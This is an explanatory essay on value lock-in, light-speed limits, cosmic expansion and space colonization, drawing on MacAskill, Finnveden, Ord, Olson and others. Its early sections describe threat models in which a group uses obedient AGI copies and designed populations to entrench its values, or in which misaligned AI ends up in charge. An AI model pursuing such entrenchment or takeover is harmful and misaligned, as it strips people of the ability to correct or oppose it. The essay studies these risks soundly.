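# Light-speed limits, space colonization and the lock-in of values

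## Value lock-in and why space settlement bears on it

Value lock-in is an event that greatly narrows the set of values that powerful actors could ever hold. The actors may be people, governments or machines, and their values are whatever they ultimately try to bring about or protect, such as a religion, a constitution, the happiness of all creatures or the glory of one family. Most discussion of value lock-in concerns artificial intelligence. An AI transition is the period in which AI comes to do all or nearly all the work that people can do, and power shifts as a result. During this period, one group might win control of Earth and then use AI to keep its values in force long after its founders would otherwise have died.

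Suppose a group does this and wants its values to rule for ever. Does the size of space stop it?

Within the solar system, distance would hardly hinder such a group. Light, and so any radio message, crosses the asteroid belt in about an hour, as the philosopher William MacAskill notes in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2020). But light takes four years to reach the closest star system, 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, and millions to travel between galaxies. Because of this delay, called light lag, a ruler on Earth who asked a colony in the closest star system whether it still kept the law would wait eight years for a reply. For a colony 50,000 light-years away, the wait would be 100,000 years, about twenty times the length of recorded history.

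A regime could not stay on Earth forever. Changes in the Sun will kill all complex life there in one to two billion years, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) point out in *AGI and Lock-in*, and will probably destroy the planet in seven or eight billion. A regime that cared only about outliving the Earth could settle a few neighbouring star systems and communicate with them at a delay of a few years. One that cared about what happens in the rest of space would have to go much farther. It would also have to watch for emigrants, since anyone who escaped its control could build a separate civilization and one day threaten it. *AGI and Lock-in* therefore lists unauthorized space travel among the few things that a world-ruling institution may need to prevent.

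### What the terms mean

*AGI and Lock-in* defines a feature of the future as locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards, because far fewer possibilities still have a non-trivial probability. It calls the lock-in of values global value lock-in. Before it happens, powerful actors might end up with any of many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller subset, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt values from outside it. The probabilities are roughly those that an imaginary observer would assign after watching millions of civilizations like ours, while still treating the weather or the exact DNA of future people as chance.

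Lock-in does not require the world to stop changing. If a thousand constitutions were once possible, a society that alternates between two of them forever has locked something in. Human extinction also counts as lock-in. More surprisingly, so does an event in which many independent groups send settlers in different directions and global coordination becomes permanently impossible. That event fixes one feature of the future, the lack of any common authority, but may leave each group's values undetermined.

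In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) instead uses "lock-in" to mean that key aspects of a civilization's future become "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues object that this definition requires saying who is unable to make the change, which is hard when somebody has designed the population to dislike it. The inhabitants of a planet might, for example, be able to vote out its founding creed but never do so because their makers gave them no wish to. Ord also has a narrower purpose, to sort existential catastrophes by what they make permanent: a world without humans, a world without civilization, or a civilization stuck in a terrible form. The definition in terms of uncertainty is neutral, and would apply equally to a permanent guarantee of human rights. Finnveden and colleagues admit that it does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze somebody's current best guess from the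 settled opinion of a society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind.

MacAskill would rather drop the term "lock-in" for most purposes. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the AI transition, he objects that the term suggests a state nobody can escape, when some of the central cases involve rulers who could change course but won't. He instead uses "persistent path-dependence" for effects that meet three conditions: they could easily have failed to occur, they last for a meaningful fraction of civilization's lifetime, and they predictably change how good the future is in expectation. His example is whether the United States or China comes to dominate the world after superintelligence. The winner's system of government might later change beyond recognition, but the long-run future could still differ depending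 on which country had won. On this account, lock-in is a large amount of predictable path-dependence, with no sharp line between it and smaller amounts.

Lock-in doesn't have to happen at a single moment. A world government sure of ten years in power could use them to secure twenty more, and use those to secure another forty. MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in the future's value, mostly through events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This figure is one philosopher's judgment rather than a measurement.

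The opposite of lock-in is value drift, a change in the values of an agent or society that its earlier self did not choose and would not endorse. A society that changes its mind by following a procedure it set up for moral debate has therefore not drifted, and it may even have locked the procedure in. Drift is harder to tell apart from this kind of change in practice. One test in *AGI and Lock-in* is to give an earlier, less informed version of a mind a faithful summary of what the later version now wants. If the earlier version is confident that the later one has broken a rule the earlier one never wanted broken, that is good evidence of drift.

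### Why AI might make lock-in possible

Past regimes faced a few recurring threats: leaders died and their successors saw things differently, soldiers and officials stopped obeying, foreigners invaded, and new technology favoured new ways of living. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would weaken several of these threats. It does not age, its owner can keep copies in many places, and its designers can choose its goals if they know how. The Forethought essay describes how a dominant power might combine these properties to preserve a constitution. The power would give an AGI the goal of enforcing the constitution, store copies of it, and put it in charge of military and police machines that block any attempt to build disloyal ones. As the working systems learned and changed, the power would reload the original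 to check whether they had strayed from the constitution's intended meaning.

The same technology would work on people. MacAskill suggests that if Stalin had been able to train an AI to imitate him closely, every member of the Politburo, the police and the army could have been a copy of him. Lock-in could also look gentler and require no immortal ruler. Most future minds will probably be artificial, and somebody will choose their preferences. A government would not need a secret police if its population were designed to approve of it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) emphasize loyalty, arguing that a regime can hardly ensure that its human supporters never waver but could do so far more easily with AI supporters.

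This case concerns what would be feasible, and it depends on solving the alignment problem of getting an AI to have the goals its makers intend. Without a solution, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI to end up in charge, which would hardly bring back the changing human politics of the past. They are most confident about millions of years of stability on Earth, since a society willing to give up growth and new technology would have few occasions to change its values. For trillions of years they say "more likely than not", alien civilizations aside, while granting that they cannot exclude every source of drift. Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), calls immortality alone far from sufficient for either stable values or a takeover, and an analysis by Anders Sandberg that Finnveden and colleagues cite found that abolishing ageing would have kept the average dictator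 in power only about four years longer. But the scheme for preserving a constitution also relies on copying, checking and a monopoly of force, so these points do not refute the case. Holden Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in "most important century"*, listed lock-in among the weakest parts of his own case for the importance of this century and called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy", but he was writing before *AGI and Lock-in* made the fuller argument.

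### Three outcomes in space

Space settlement makes the scheme's checking step difficult. *AGI and Lock-in* recommends that an institution with complicated goals have one central body interpret them, so that everyone can coordinate around its rulings, but only as far as the speed of light permits. A colony thousands of light-years away has to settle most questions itself. People often conflate three different answers to whether its values would then stay the same.

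A million years after their founding, three colonies a thousand light-years apart could be in one of three situations. Under universal lock-in, one value system holds across everything the civilization ever settles, so all three colonies still keep the creed of the power that ruled Earth when the ships left, and nothing is likely to change that. Under divided lock-in, three rival powers founded one colony each, say a theocracy, a democracy and a libertarian order, and each colony has kept its founders' values with no prospect of conversion or conquest. With no lock-in, the first colony has changed its creed four times, the second has split into factions, the third has fallen to invaders from the second, and nobody could say what any of them will value in another million years.

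The last two histories would be easy to confuse on a single visit because both contain colonies that disagree. They differ in whether the colonies' values are fixed. Colonies might drift for ten thousand years, then gain the means to fix their values and each lock in whatever it believed by that time. The result would be divided lock-in, though Earth's rulers would have chosen none of the values in it. Rivals might also arrange a division on purpose before anyone leaves, since advanced AI could, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, enforce agreements that persist even if both parties come to regret them.

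Definitions of "global" lock-in differ on whether it can occur in a future divided among rivals with fixed values. Riedel's 2021 definition, as reported in *What is lock-in?*, requires an AGI singleton with stable values, and counts the lock-in as global if it applies to all life that originates on Earth. (A singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term, is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level.) Three permanent rivals would not meet this definition. They would meet the later one in *AGI and Lock-in*, provided that far more than three value systems had been possible before. A million colonies with a million different fixed creeds might meet neither definition, because hardly any creeds would have been ruled out. The division of space among the colonies would still be permanent.

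### What is at stake, and four views

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "We live during the hinge of history". One possible reason to believe this is what MacAskill calls the Value Lock-In view, that a coming technology, most likely AI, will let the people alive at the time maintain their values indefinitely and so control the broad course of civilization. The Milky Way has about a hundred billion stars, and MacAskill estimates that if people settled one in a thousand of them with populations like Earth's, a trillion trillion people would be still to come. Under universal lock-in, a few decades of politics on one planet would set the values that all of them live under. Under divided lock-in, those decades might decide who gets a share and how large it is. With no lock-in, their effect on anyone's values could fade. MacAskill himself thinks it quite unlikely that people today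 are among the most influential who will ever live, but Andreas Mogensen criticizes the arguments for that conclusion in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* (2022).

There are four main views on which outcome to expect. The first is that light lag and long isolation make the colonies' values diverge, whatever Earth's rulers intended. The second is that the settlers who expand fastest or survive best fill most of space, so competition determines which values prevail without anyone planning it. The third is that self-replicating probes, automated craft that build copies of themselves and an industrial base from material at their destination, can carry exact copies of values over any distance, so whoever controls the launch could lock in their values universally. The fourth is that the first settlers to reach each region keep it, because holding a star system is much easier than conquering one,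 so the first wave of settlement permanently divides space among several value systems.

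## How far ships and signals can reach in an expanding universe

All four views start from the fact that nothing travels faster than light. A message from Earth takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the two planets are in their orbits, and about four hours to reach Neptune. A government on Earth could not hold a conversation with a colony on Mars, but it could send an order and read the colony's report within the hour. Beyond the solar system, the delay grows from four years at the nearest star to 100,000 years across the Milky Way and 2.5 million years to Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy. Ships are slower still, and one travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take a million years to cross the Milky Way.

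At all these scales, messages can go back and forth for as long as somebody survives at both ends. Over much greater distances, the expansion of space makes each exchange slower than the last and eventually impossible.

### The affectable universe

Distant galaxies are moving away from the Milky Way and from one another, and a galaxy twice as far away recedes twice as fast. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, compares them to marks on a stretching rubber band. The expansion slowed for the first 7.5 billion years or so after the Big Bang and has sped up since. Cosmologists attribute the acceleration to dark energy, an unexplained form of energy that fills space. In the standard model of cosmology, its density stays constant as space grows, so the acceleration never ends, and distances between far-apart galaxies eventually double every 12 billion years.

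To work out how far anything can travel in such a universe, cosmologists divide out the stretching. The comoving distance between two galaxies is the distance between them today, and it stays roughly the same however far apart expansion later carries them. By this measure light slows down. A flash that leaves Earth now covers about 8 billion light-years of comoving distance in its first 12 billion years. Over the next 12 billion years, with space about twice its present size or more, it covers only about 4 billion, then 2 billion, and so on. The sum of these distances never passes a fixed total. If a(t) is the scale factor, meaning the size of space at time t relative to its size today, the total is

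Rmax = ∫ dt / a(t), from now to the infinite future, with the speed of light set to 1.

This comes to about 16.5 billion light-years, and Ord calls the region within that distance the affectable universe. The physicist S. Jay Olson uses 16.6 billion, and the figures in *The Shared Causal Pasts and Futures of Cosmological Events* (2013) imply 16.7 billion. These small differences do not matter for any argument about values.

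The affectable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies, fewer than 5 per cent of those in the observable universe. Some of them are already receding faster than light, but a signal can still reach them because the expanding space behind it carries it along too. About three galaxies a year become permanently unreachable. By Ord's figures, waiting a million years would reduce the number of reachable galaxies by about 0.02 per cent, a hundred million years by about 2 per cent, and a billion years by about 20 per cent. A civilization could therefore take a very long time to decide what it valued before it sent out any ships, provided that nobody else launched first.

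Ships that average some fraction of the speed of light can reach that fraction of the distance light can. Since volume grows with the cube of distance, ships at a tenth of light speed could reach only a thousandth as many galaxies as ships close to light speed. Expansion gradually slows a coasting ship relative to the galaxies it passes, so to maintain its speed a settlement wave would advance in hops, with settlers stopping in one galaxy to build the ships for the next. Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, found that on a simulated map of 44,215 galaxies, the shortest route to a galaxy using hops of at most 60 million light-years was on average only about 1 per cent longer than a straight line. A sphere growing at a constant speed is therefore a fair approximation of the wave. The wave would reach half the galaxies it could ever reach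 within 30 billion years, and 99 per cent within 100 billion.

### How many messages a colony can exchange with home

A settled region that large could not all stay in touch with its origin. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculates how much of it could. Every stage of a mission takes time, so for each stage Olson subtracts from Rmax the comoving distance that light could have covered in that time.

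Suppose that a ship leaves home today at an average speed v, written as a fraction of the speed of light, and founds a colony at comoving distance R. During the journey light could have gone R/v, so the journey costs R/v. The colony then signals home, home replies, the colony answers the reply, and so on. Each of these messages travels at the speed of light and costs R. If the budget runs out after exactly n messages, then

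R/v + nR = Rmax.

Solving for R gives the distance at which exactly n messages are possible:

Rₙ = v Rmax / (1 + vn).

Setting n to 0 gives R₀ = v Rmax, the farthest that the ships ever get. A new colony within R₁ can tell home that it exists, and one within R₂ can also hear back. Because volume goes with the cube of the radius, the share of the civilization's final volume that lies within Rₙ is (Rₙ/R₀)³, which simplifies to

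1 / (1 + vn)³.

Rmax has cancelled out, so the shares depend only on the speed of the ships.

| Average speed of ships (fraction of light speed) | Farthest reach (billion light-years) | Share of final volume that can never signal home | Share that can signal home and hear a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 25% | 58% |
| 0.26 | 4.3 | 50% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 8.3 | 70% | 12.5% |
| 1 (the limit) | 16.6 | 87.5% | 4% |

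Faster ships increase both the number of galaxies that can stay in contact with home and the number settled beyond contact. At a tenth of light speed, R₁ is 1.5 billion light-years. Close to light speed it is 8.3 billion, and the region inside it has more than 150 times the volume. A slow civilization has a larger share of its galaxies in contact only because it never reaches most of the places that would be out of touch. These shares are therefore not a reason for a power that wants to stay in touch with its colonies to use slow ships.

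Olson's count begins with the colony's first message, so it leaves out what home can send beforehand. Light overtakes any ship, so home could send instructions after the settlers even if they would never be able to answer. If the ships travel at half the speed of light, home could continue for about 12 billion years to send signals towards the most distant galaxies they will ever reach. A ruler could revise the law for those colonies long after the launch, but would never learn whether anyone had obeyed. Each colony beyond R₁ could exchange messages with its neighbours, and those with theirs, but relaying a message through them would not get it home, because no relay is faster than a direct beam of light.

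The limit also affects who would have a reason to settle the outer region. Nick Bostrom has argued that even a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet would want the resources of distant galaxies, to build better computers and stronger defences. Olson points out that this motive ends at R₁, because nothing from beyond it can ever be of use at home. Settlement would continue past R₁ only if the founders valued distant colonies for their own sake, or if each new colony found its own reason to settle the next galaxy. In the second case, expansion would continue even if the colonies' goals changed.

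Rearranging the budget gives the number of messages possible at a known distance: n = Rmax/R − 1/v. For nearby galaxies, the 1/v term hardly matters. NGC 300, the nearest large galaxy not gravitationally bound to the Milky Way's group, is about 6 million light-years away. A colony there could exchange about 2,770 messages with the Milky Way, or nearly 1,400 questions with their answers. For the IC 342 group, at 11 million light-years, the number is about 1,510, and for the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, at 230 million, about 70. The exchange would slow over time. About half of the 2,770 messages would fall within the next 12 billion years. Near the end, when the gap has stretched from 6 million light-years to more than 10 billion, each message would take billions of years to arrive.

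### Delay and causal separation

Gravity holds planets, galaxies and clusters of galaxies together even as the universe expands. The Milky Way belongs to one such bound system, the Local Group, along with Andromeda and about 50 other galaxies, most of them small. Expansion doesn't limit how many messages can be exchanged within the group. A radio signal to a colony on the far side of the Milky Way would take roughly 100,000 years to arrive, whether it was sent now or in a trillion years.

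Groups of galaxies bound by gravity eventually become causally separated, after which no signal sent from one can reach another. Ord calculates that the Local Group will lose contact with its last neighbours in about 150 billion years, and cites two earlier estimates of 100 billion and 175 billion. Contact with more distant places ends sooner, in about half of Ord's 150 billion years for Perseus–Pisces, and galaxies at the edge of the affectable universe are leaving it now. Ord calls the time before the Local Group's isolation the era of connection and the time after it the era of isolation.

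Only the expansion of space can put two probes beyond the reach of each other's signals. Without it, two probes that leave in opposite directions, each at 0.7 of light speed, move apart at about 0.94 of light speed as measured from either one, and a signal from one will still catch the other. In a discussion of the forum post *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, one commenter suggested that probes leaving in opposite directions at almost the speed of light would move apart at almost twice that speed, so that no disaster could ever reach them all. Another replied that speeds do not add up like that.

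So anyone who argues that colonies within one galaxy will come to hold different values has to base the argument on communication delay alone. Before the Local Group is isolated, there is time to send more than a million messages across the full width of the Milky Way, each sent after the last arrives. Whether that is enough to hold a civilization together depends on how much values would change in 100,000 years without an answer, and on whether news or a fleet from elsewhere could change them back.

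Causal separation, unlike delay, makes it impossible for outsiders to correct, conquer or convert a colony, whether the colony has kept its founders' values or dropped them. Ord counts this partly as a benefit, since a disaster in one region could no longer spread to the rest. But Ord also lists value drift among the dangers for a civilization on this scale, and suggests that it would have to keep its outposts' goals in harmony while they were still in contact and set each of them on a good course before contact ended. Separation does not itself lock in a colony's values, since a colony that still had the means to change them could go on doing so for trillions of years without outside interference.

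A power that cared more about unity than size could avoid separation by staying inside one gravitationally bound system, such as the Local Group. That group will become more compact as the Milky Way and Andromeda merge, and the dwarf galaxies around them will have joined them by about 450 billion years from now. A more ambitious power might move to the Virgo cluster, which is 50 million light-years away and has about a thousand galaxies. In either case, staying in permanent contact would mean giving up nearly all of the other 20 billion galaxies.

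### If dark energy is weakening

The dates and distances above assume that dark energy stays constant, but recent surveys have cast doubt on this. The first three years of data from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which is mapping almost 50 million galaxies, suggest that the expansion is still accelerating but that dark energy is weakening. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) reports that the DESI team puts the chance of a fluke at 1 in 50,000. The astrophysicist Catherine Heymans finds the result very convincing, but the cosmologist George Efstathiou thinks the team has misinterpreted its data and is more than 50,000 to 1 confident of this. The final results of the Dark Energy Survey do not quite fit the standard model either, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026).

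One less dramatic explanation is that unevenly spread matter could make dark energy appear to change. Macpherson and Valogiannis (2026), in *On the potential for inhomogeneities to mimic an evolving dark energy*, simulated a universe with uneven matter and dark energy that is constant on average. One of 20 simulated observers at different places in it would have inferred a change in dark energy consistent with DESI's. This shows that the effect is possible, but 20 observers are too few to establish how common it is.

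Contact between galaxies depends on how far dark energy weakens, if it weakens at all. Physicists describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, which is exactly −1 if dark energy is constant. Ord explains that if w settles anywhere between −1 and −1/3, expansion still accelerates and only a finite number of galaxies are within reach, so the situation is roughly the same as with constant dark energy. If w settles above −1/3, light could eventually reach any galaxy, and no two places would ever lose contact for good. If w stayed below −1, expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and even atoms.

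*Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026) reports that DESI's data, combined with other measurements, favour a value for dark energy's equation of state somewhat above −1 today and below −1 in the past. The expansion is still accelerating (Lea, *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*, June 2026). On present evidence, causal separation goes away only if dark energy keeps weakening, which it might. Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, fitted one specific model of decaying dark energy to the data and found a 93.8 per cent preference for a future transition that could end with the universe collapsing. If it did collapse, galaxies would fall back together and every civilization would face the same deadline.

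Light lag within a galaxy is the same under all of these models, at least until the universe collapses or galaxies are torn apart. Dark energy therefore matters to arguments that rely on causal separation, but not to the argument that delay makes colonies' values diverge.

### Other civilizations as a limit

The discussion so far has treated the affectable universe as empty. If another civilization is also expanding, it will limit how far any value system from Earth can spread, however firmly its holders have locked it in. Even a civilization that starts outside the affectable universe, up to 33 billion light-years away (twice the affectable radius), could reach some of the galaxies that ships from Earth could reach.

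Olson works out where the border between two civilizations would run if both expand at the same speed and whichever reaches a galaxy first keeps it. If they start at the same moment, they meet on a plane halfway between their homes. If one starts earlier, its front has already covered some distance when the other launches, and this lead stays constant. Every point on the border is therefore farther from the older civilization's home than from the younger one's by the length of the lead. This makes the border a hyperboloid, a bowl-shaped surface that curves around the younger civilization.

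The faster both civilizations expand, the smaller the fraction of its potential volume the latecomer can reach first. Suppose that people on Earth are about to launch their first ships when they see a civilization 3 billion light-years away at the very start of its expansion. If the alien ships travel at 0.9 of light speed, they have already covered nine-tenths of the distance to Earth by the time people see this. Olson's formula implies that Earth's civilization would end up with about 35 per cent of the volume it could otherwise have had if both sides travel at half the speed of light, but only about 6 per cent if both travel at 0.9. Above roughly 0.75 of light speed, faster ships on both sides reduce not only this percentage but also the volume itself. Two such neighbours, at right angles to each other in the sky, would completely enclose Earth's civilization at speeds above about 0.76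 of light speed.

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) argue in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* that such civilizations are common, although nobody has seen one. Their model, now known as "grabby aliens", begins with the puzzle that humans seem to have appeared strangely early. If life has to pass through several very unlikely steps to reach humanity's level, the chance that it has done so on a given planet rises steeply with time. With six steps, the chance grows as the sixth power of the time available. Most stars will last longer than the Sun, some of them about two thousand times longer, so nearly all advanced life should appear long after today.

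The model's solution is a deadline after which no new civilizations can arise. Grabby civilizations expand quickly, visibly change the regions they hold and prevent newcomers from arising there. Eventually they fill the universe, so any civilization that finds itself in an empty region must have arrived before then. Hanson and colleagues set the model's three parameters from the history of life on Earth, today's date and the absence of large altered regions in the sky. That absence suggests fast expansion, because slow-moving aliens would have been visible long before they arrived, whereas almost any very fast ones that humans could see would already have reached Earth.

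If these results are right, Earth's descendants would have little room to expand. Grabby civilizations would already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume, and people from Earth could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. If civilizations stop expanding where they meet and keep what they hold, each would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Even 30 million is only about a thousandth of the galaxies in the affectable universe.

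These numbers depend on the assumption about unlikely steps, which Mills and colleagues forcefully challenged in 2025, as Kipping (2026) notes in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*. Without those steps, humans may not be early, and the main reason to believe in the deadline disappears. Kipping offers a simpler model that leaves them out and has three inputs: how often a galaxy gives rise to something that spreads and makes the places it reaches uninhabitable for observers like us, how fast it spreads, and when the first cases could appear. If the earliest appeared 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and spread at a tenth of light speed, half the universe would be full by now even if only about one galaxy in a million had produced one. Close to light speed, one in a billion would be enough. Slightly higher rates would fill almost all of the universe.

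Kipping's model shows how low the rate must be for humans to have the affectable universe to themselves, but it does not estimate the true rate. Rivals with near-light-speed ships could come from anywhere within a sphere 33 billion light-years in radius. That sphere contains about 160 billion galaxies, so such expansion would have to start in fewer than about one in 160 billion galaxies. Humanity's own existence is only weak evidence about the true rate, because what can be inferred from it depends on a disputed choice between rules for reasoning from the fact that one exists. One rule, which favours hypotheses with more observers like us, gives the most weight to a universe about 63 per cent full. Another barely distinguishes between a nearly empty universe and a nearly full one.

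Expanding civilizations could exist even though the sky looks empty. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review that draws on Olson's models, puts the typical distance to such civilizations at around a billion light-years. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread without harvesting energy on a scale that telescopes would notice. An infrared survey found no obvious case of a galaxy dominated by industrial waste heat, which is evidence against conspicuous civilizations but not quiet ones. Ord adds that a patient civilization could postpone all visible activity in each galaxy until light from that galaxy could no longer outrun the civilization's expansion, so its neighbours would learn of it only when it arrived. If grabby civilizations are this hard to see, the case for very fast expansion in Hanson and colleagues' model also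 fails, because it relies on humans not having noticed any.

Rival civilizations would shrink the region in which Earth's civilization could lock in its values, but would make lock-in easier in one respect. Suppose Earth's civilization ended up with 30 million galaxies in a roughly round region, with a border about 1.5 billion light-years from home. If its ships travelled at half the speed of light, a new colony at the border could still exchange about nine messages with Earth's galaxy, and all of the civilization's territory would be close enough to signal home. One value system might then hold across everything it had settled, while the universe as a whole remained divided among civilizations with separate origins.

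## The view that distance makes colonies' values diverge

Several writers conclude from light lag that no civilization could keep one set of values across the stars. Put as strongly as possible, their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Separate communities keep the same values only if they stay in contact, and only if that contact is faster than the rate at which their cultures change.
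2. Light lag makes contact between most stars slower than that.
3. Each colony's values will therefore change independently of the others'.
4. Once colonies with different values have spread out, nobody will be able to bring them back into agreement.
5. So no value system will ever hold across everything the civilization settles.

If the argument works, it rules out universal lock-in but not divided lock-in.

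### Why one culture might not span the stars

Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014) give the fullest statement of the view in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*. They were astronomers preparing to search other galaxies for the waste heat of enormous alien civilizations, and had to consider why no aliens seem to have come to Earth. One popular answer is that aliens prefer to stay at home. Michael Hart objected in 1975 that such a preference would have to last. The inhabitants of a planet around Vega might have had no interest in space travel in 600,000 BC, but their descendants might have felt differently a thousand years later, or a thousand years after that. The same lack of interest would have to persist on every other inhabited planet. Wright and colleagues use the term "monocultural fallacy" for the mistake of taking an explanation that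 could fit one culture and applying it to every culture in the galaxy, for all time.

Wright and colleagues think people make the same mistake when they treat a whole species as one culture. They argue that a culture depends on coordination and collective action, which become harder as messages take longer to arrive and the threat of force grows more remote. Once light takes a large part of a lifetime to travel between two colonies, or much longer than their cultures take to change, the two can no longer act as a single culture. An "interstellar Napoleon", as they put it, could not hope to control colonies more than one light-lifetime away, which is the distance light travels in a lifetime.

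An order can travel at most 80 light-years in the lifetime of a ruler with 80 years to live. A sphere of that radius around the Sun contains several thousand of the galaxy's stars, out of about a hundred billion. If the ruler also wanted to hear whether a colony had obeyed, the colony could be at most 40 light-years away. Soldiers traveling at a tenth of the speed of light could get only 8 light-years in the ruler's lifetime, far enough to reach a handful of the nearest stars.

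Beyond that range, Wright and colleagues expect a "supercivilization", a large number of separate civilizations whose shared features come from their common origin, not from coordination. They compare it to the first humans who migrated out of Africa. Neighbouring tribes could talk to each other, but news travelled by word of mouth, and the population soon spread over more than a "foot-lifetime", the distance a person could walk in one life, so no culture could unify it. Similarly, distant colonies could diverge even if each stayed in step with neighbours only a few light-years away, because contact between neighbours does not keep the two ends of a chain alike. For example, villagers from Portugal to Italy could once understand people in the next village, but a Portuguese and a Sicilian could not understand each other.

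Wright and colleagues also give some support to the premise that nobody could undo the diversity. If one faction sent self-replicating machines to wipe out everyone else, colonies on the far side of the galaxy would have millions of years to improve their technology before the machines arrived. Machines that could keep up with those colonies would themselves amount to a galaxy-wide civilization, which would be hard to keep uniform for the same reasons.

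The movement of the stars would make a rebellion harder to contain. In a deliberately pessimistic model, Wright and colleagues assume ships travelling at a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, with each colony launching one every 10,000 years. Settlers would still fill the galaxy within 100 million to a billion years. Stars drift past one another about as fast as these ships fly, so the colonies would spread like one gas mixing into another, with no clear frontier. Colonies that had changed their values would end up scattered among those that had not. This does not apply to much faster ships, because the stars would hardly move while the settlers crossed a region.

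Wright and colleagues need very little divergence for their own purpose, because a single colony in the galaxy that takes up space travel again would refute the theory that everyone stays at home. A single exception would also refute universal lock-in, taken literally. But a founder who wanted to fill the galaxy with monasteries would hardly consider the project a failure because one colony in a million had closed its monastery. Showing that the founder's effort was wasted requires showing that a large share of colonies would change.

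### The stable, galaxy-wide civilization

Holden Karnofsky defends nearly the opposite view in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* (2021). He argues that advanced AI could cause an explosion in productivity this century, after which spacecraft could spread through the galaxy and build long-lasting settlements. Whoever ran this expansion might be able to decide what sort of people would govern the settlements and what values their societies would have, and to keep both stable for billions of years. He calls the end point a "stable, galaxy-wide civilization".

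Karnofsky describes one mechanism in a footnote. If people could exist as detailed computer simulations, the designers could place them in virtual environments that reset or corrected themselves whenever society began to change in a forbidden way, such as when a certain religion gained or lost its dominance. He presents all this as a possibility with high stakes, and he estimates a better than even chance that humanity never spreads through the galaxy.

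A reader replied that a stable civilization on that scale would be surprising. History suggests that long delays in travel and communication make it hard to hold a civilization together. The world has become more unified over the past few centuries, but perhaps only because messages and journeys got faster. The speed of light limits how fast either can be between stars, so the trend could reverse. The separate civilizations would then compete, and a regime that put stability above everything else would compete badly, much as North Korea has kept its political system but is far poorer and less technologically advanced as a result.

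The reader also argued that the present would then be less crucial than Karnofsky believes, though perhaps still a very strange time to be alive. A galaxy of many unstable civilizations would try far more ways of living than a single stable one, and the outcome would depend less on its starting point.

In the reply, the reader conceded two points. Computers store data faithfully for far longer than human memory can, so the reader allowed that a society might correct its own errors in a similar way and keep its values over long times and distances. The reader was most doubtful about what would happen if somebody achieved perfect totalitarian control before the first ships left. The argument from history would then be much weaker, because no past empire fully controlled the colonists it sent out.

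### War or variety

Colonies that grow apart might fight one another. Torres, in *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018), expects them to diverge biologically as well as in their beliefs. Natural selection would act differently on each planet, and people would use technology to alter their minds and emotions, which would probably change them more. Each population would also develop its own languages, religions and political institutions. Eventually some populations might be unable to understand one another, or might doubt that the others were conscious.

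Torres then applies the security dilemma, an idea from international relations. Two neighbours who cannot trust each other both arm in self-defence, each takes the other's weapons as a threat, and both arm further, although neither wants to fight. Within a country, a government with a monopoly on force, which Thomas Hobbes called the Leviathan, can stop this spiral. Torres thinks that distance rules out a Leviathan in space. The planet candidate Gliese 581 d is about 20 light-years away, so a distress call from there would take 20 years to reach Earth, and help travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take another 80. Threats of retaliation would not keep the peace either, because among billions of armed species a victim might never learn who had attacked. In a longer article in *Futures*, Torres concluded that humanity should delay colonizing space for as long as possible.

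The blog essay *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) lays out this reasoning as explicit premises and objects that Hobbes's trap arises between people who want the same scarce things and can reach one another. Colonies that live off their own stars, seldom communicate and share no resources have little to fight about, so their isolation should reduce the danger. Staying on Earth, with its limited space and growing population, might be riskier.

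In a full reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković accepts that colonization would produce diversity, which he calls "rather indisputable", but denies that diversity has to end in war. He argues that aggression, territoriality and favouritism towards kin are products of natural selection, and that beings who no longer evolve by natural selection need not inherit them. He adds that people who stayed on Earth would also diversify as they redesigned themselves, while living much closer together. Anyone who fears diversity enough to forbid space travel would therefore have reason to suppress it on Earth too, and Ćirković blames attempts to impose uniformity for many of the worst atrocities in history.

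Ćirković also challenges the argument for divergence itself, because Torres treats all colonization alike even though communication delays differ enormously. Within the solar system they last minutes or hours, which Ćirković considers trivial. Between nearby stars they last years or decades, which he compares to the delays in ancient empires, especially if people come to live much longer. Only delays of thousands or millions of years would have some of the effects that Torres describes. A civilization confined to a few dozen neighbouring stars might therefore hold together even if its citizens were as changeable as people are now.

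Whether the colonies' values would stay diverse depends partly on who is right about interstellar war. If colonies could destroy one another, as Torres argues, one might conquer the rest and impose its own values. Ćirković holds that defenders would have an overwhelming advantage between star systems, which would protect the diversity. Anyone who expects permanent divergence therefore needs something like Ćirković's view, and cannot simply list the wars Torres fears among its consequences.

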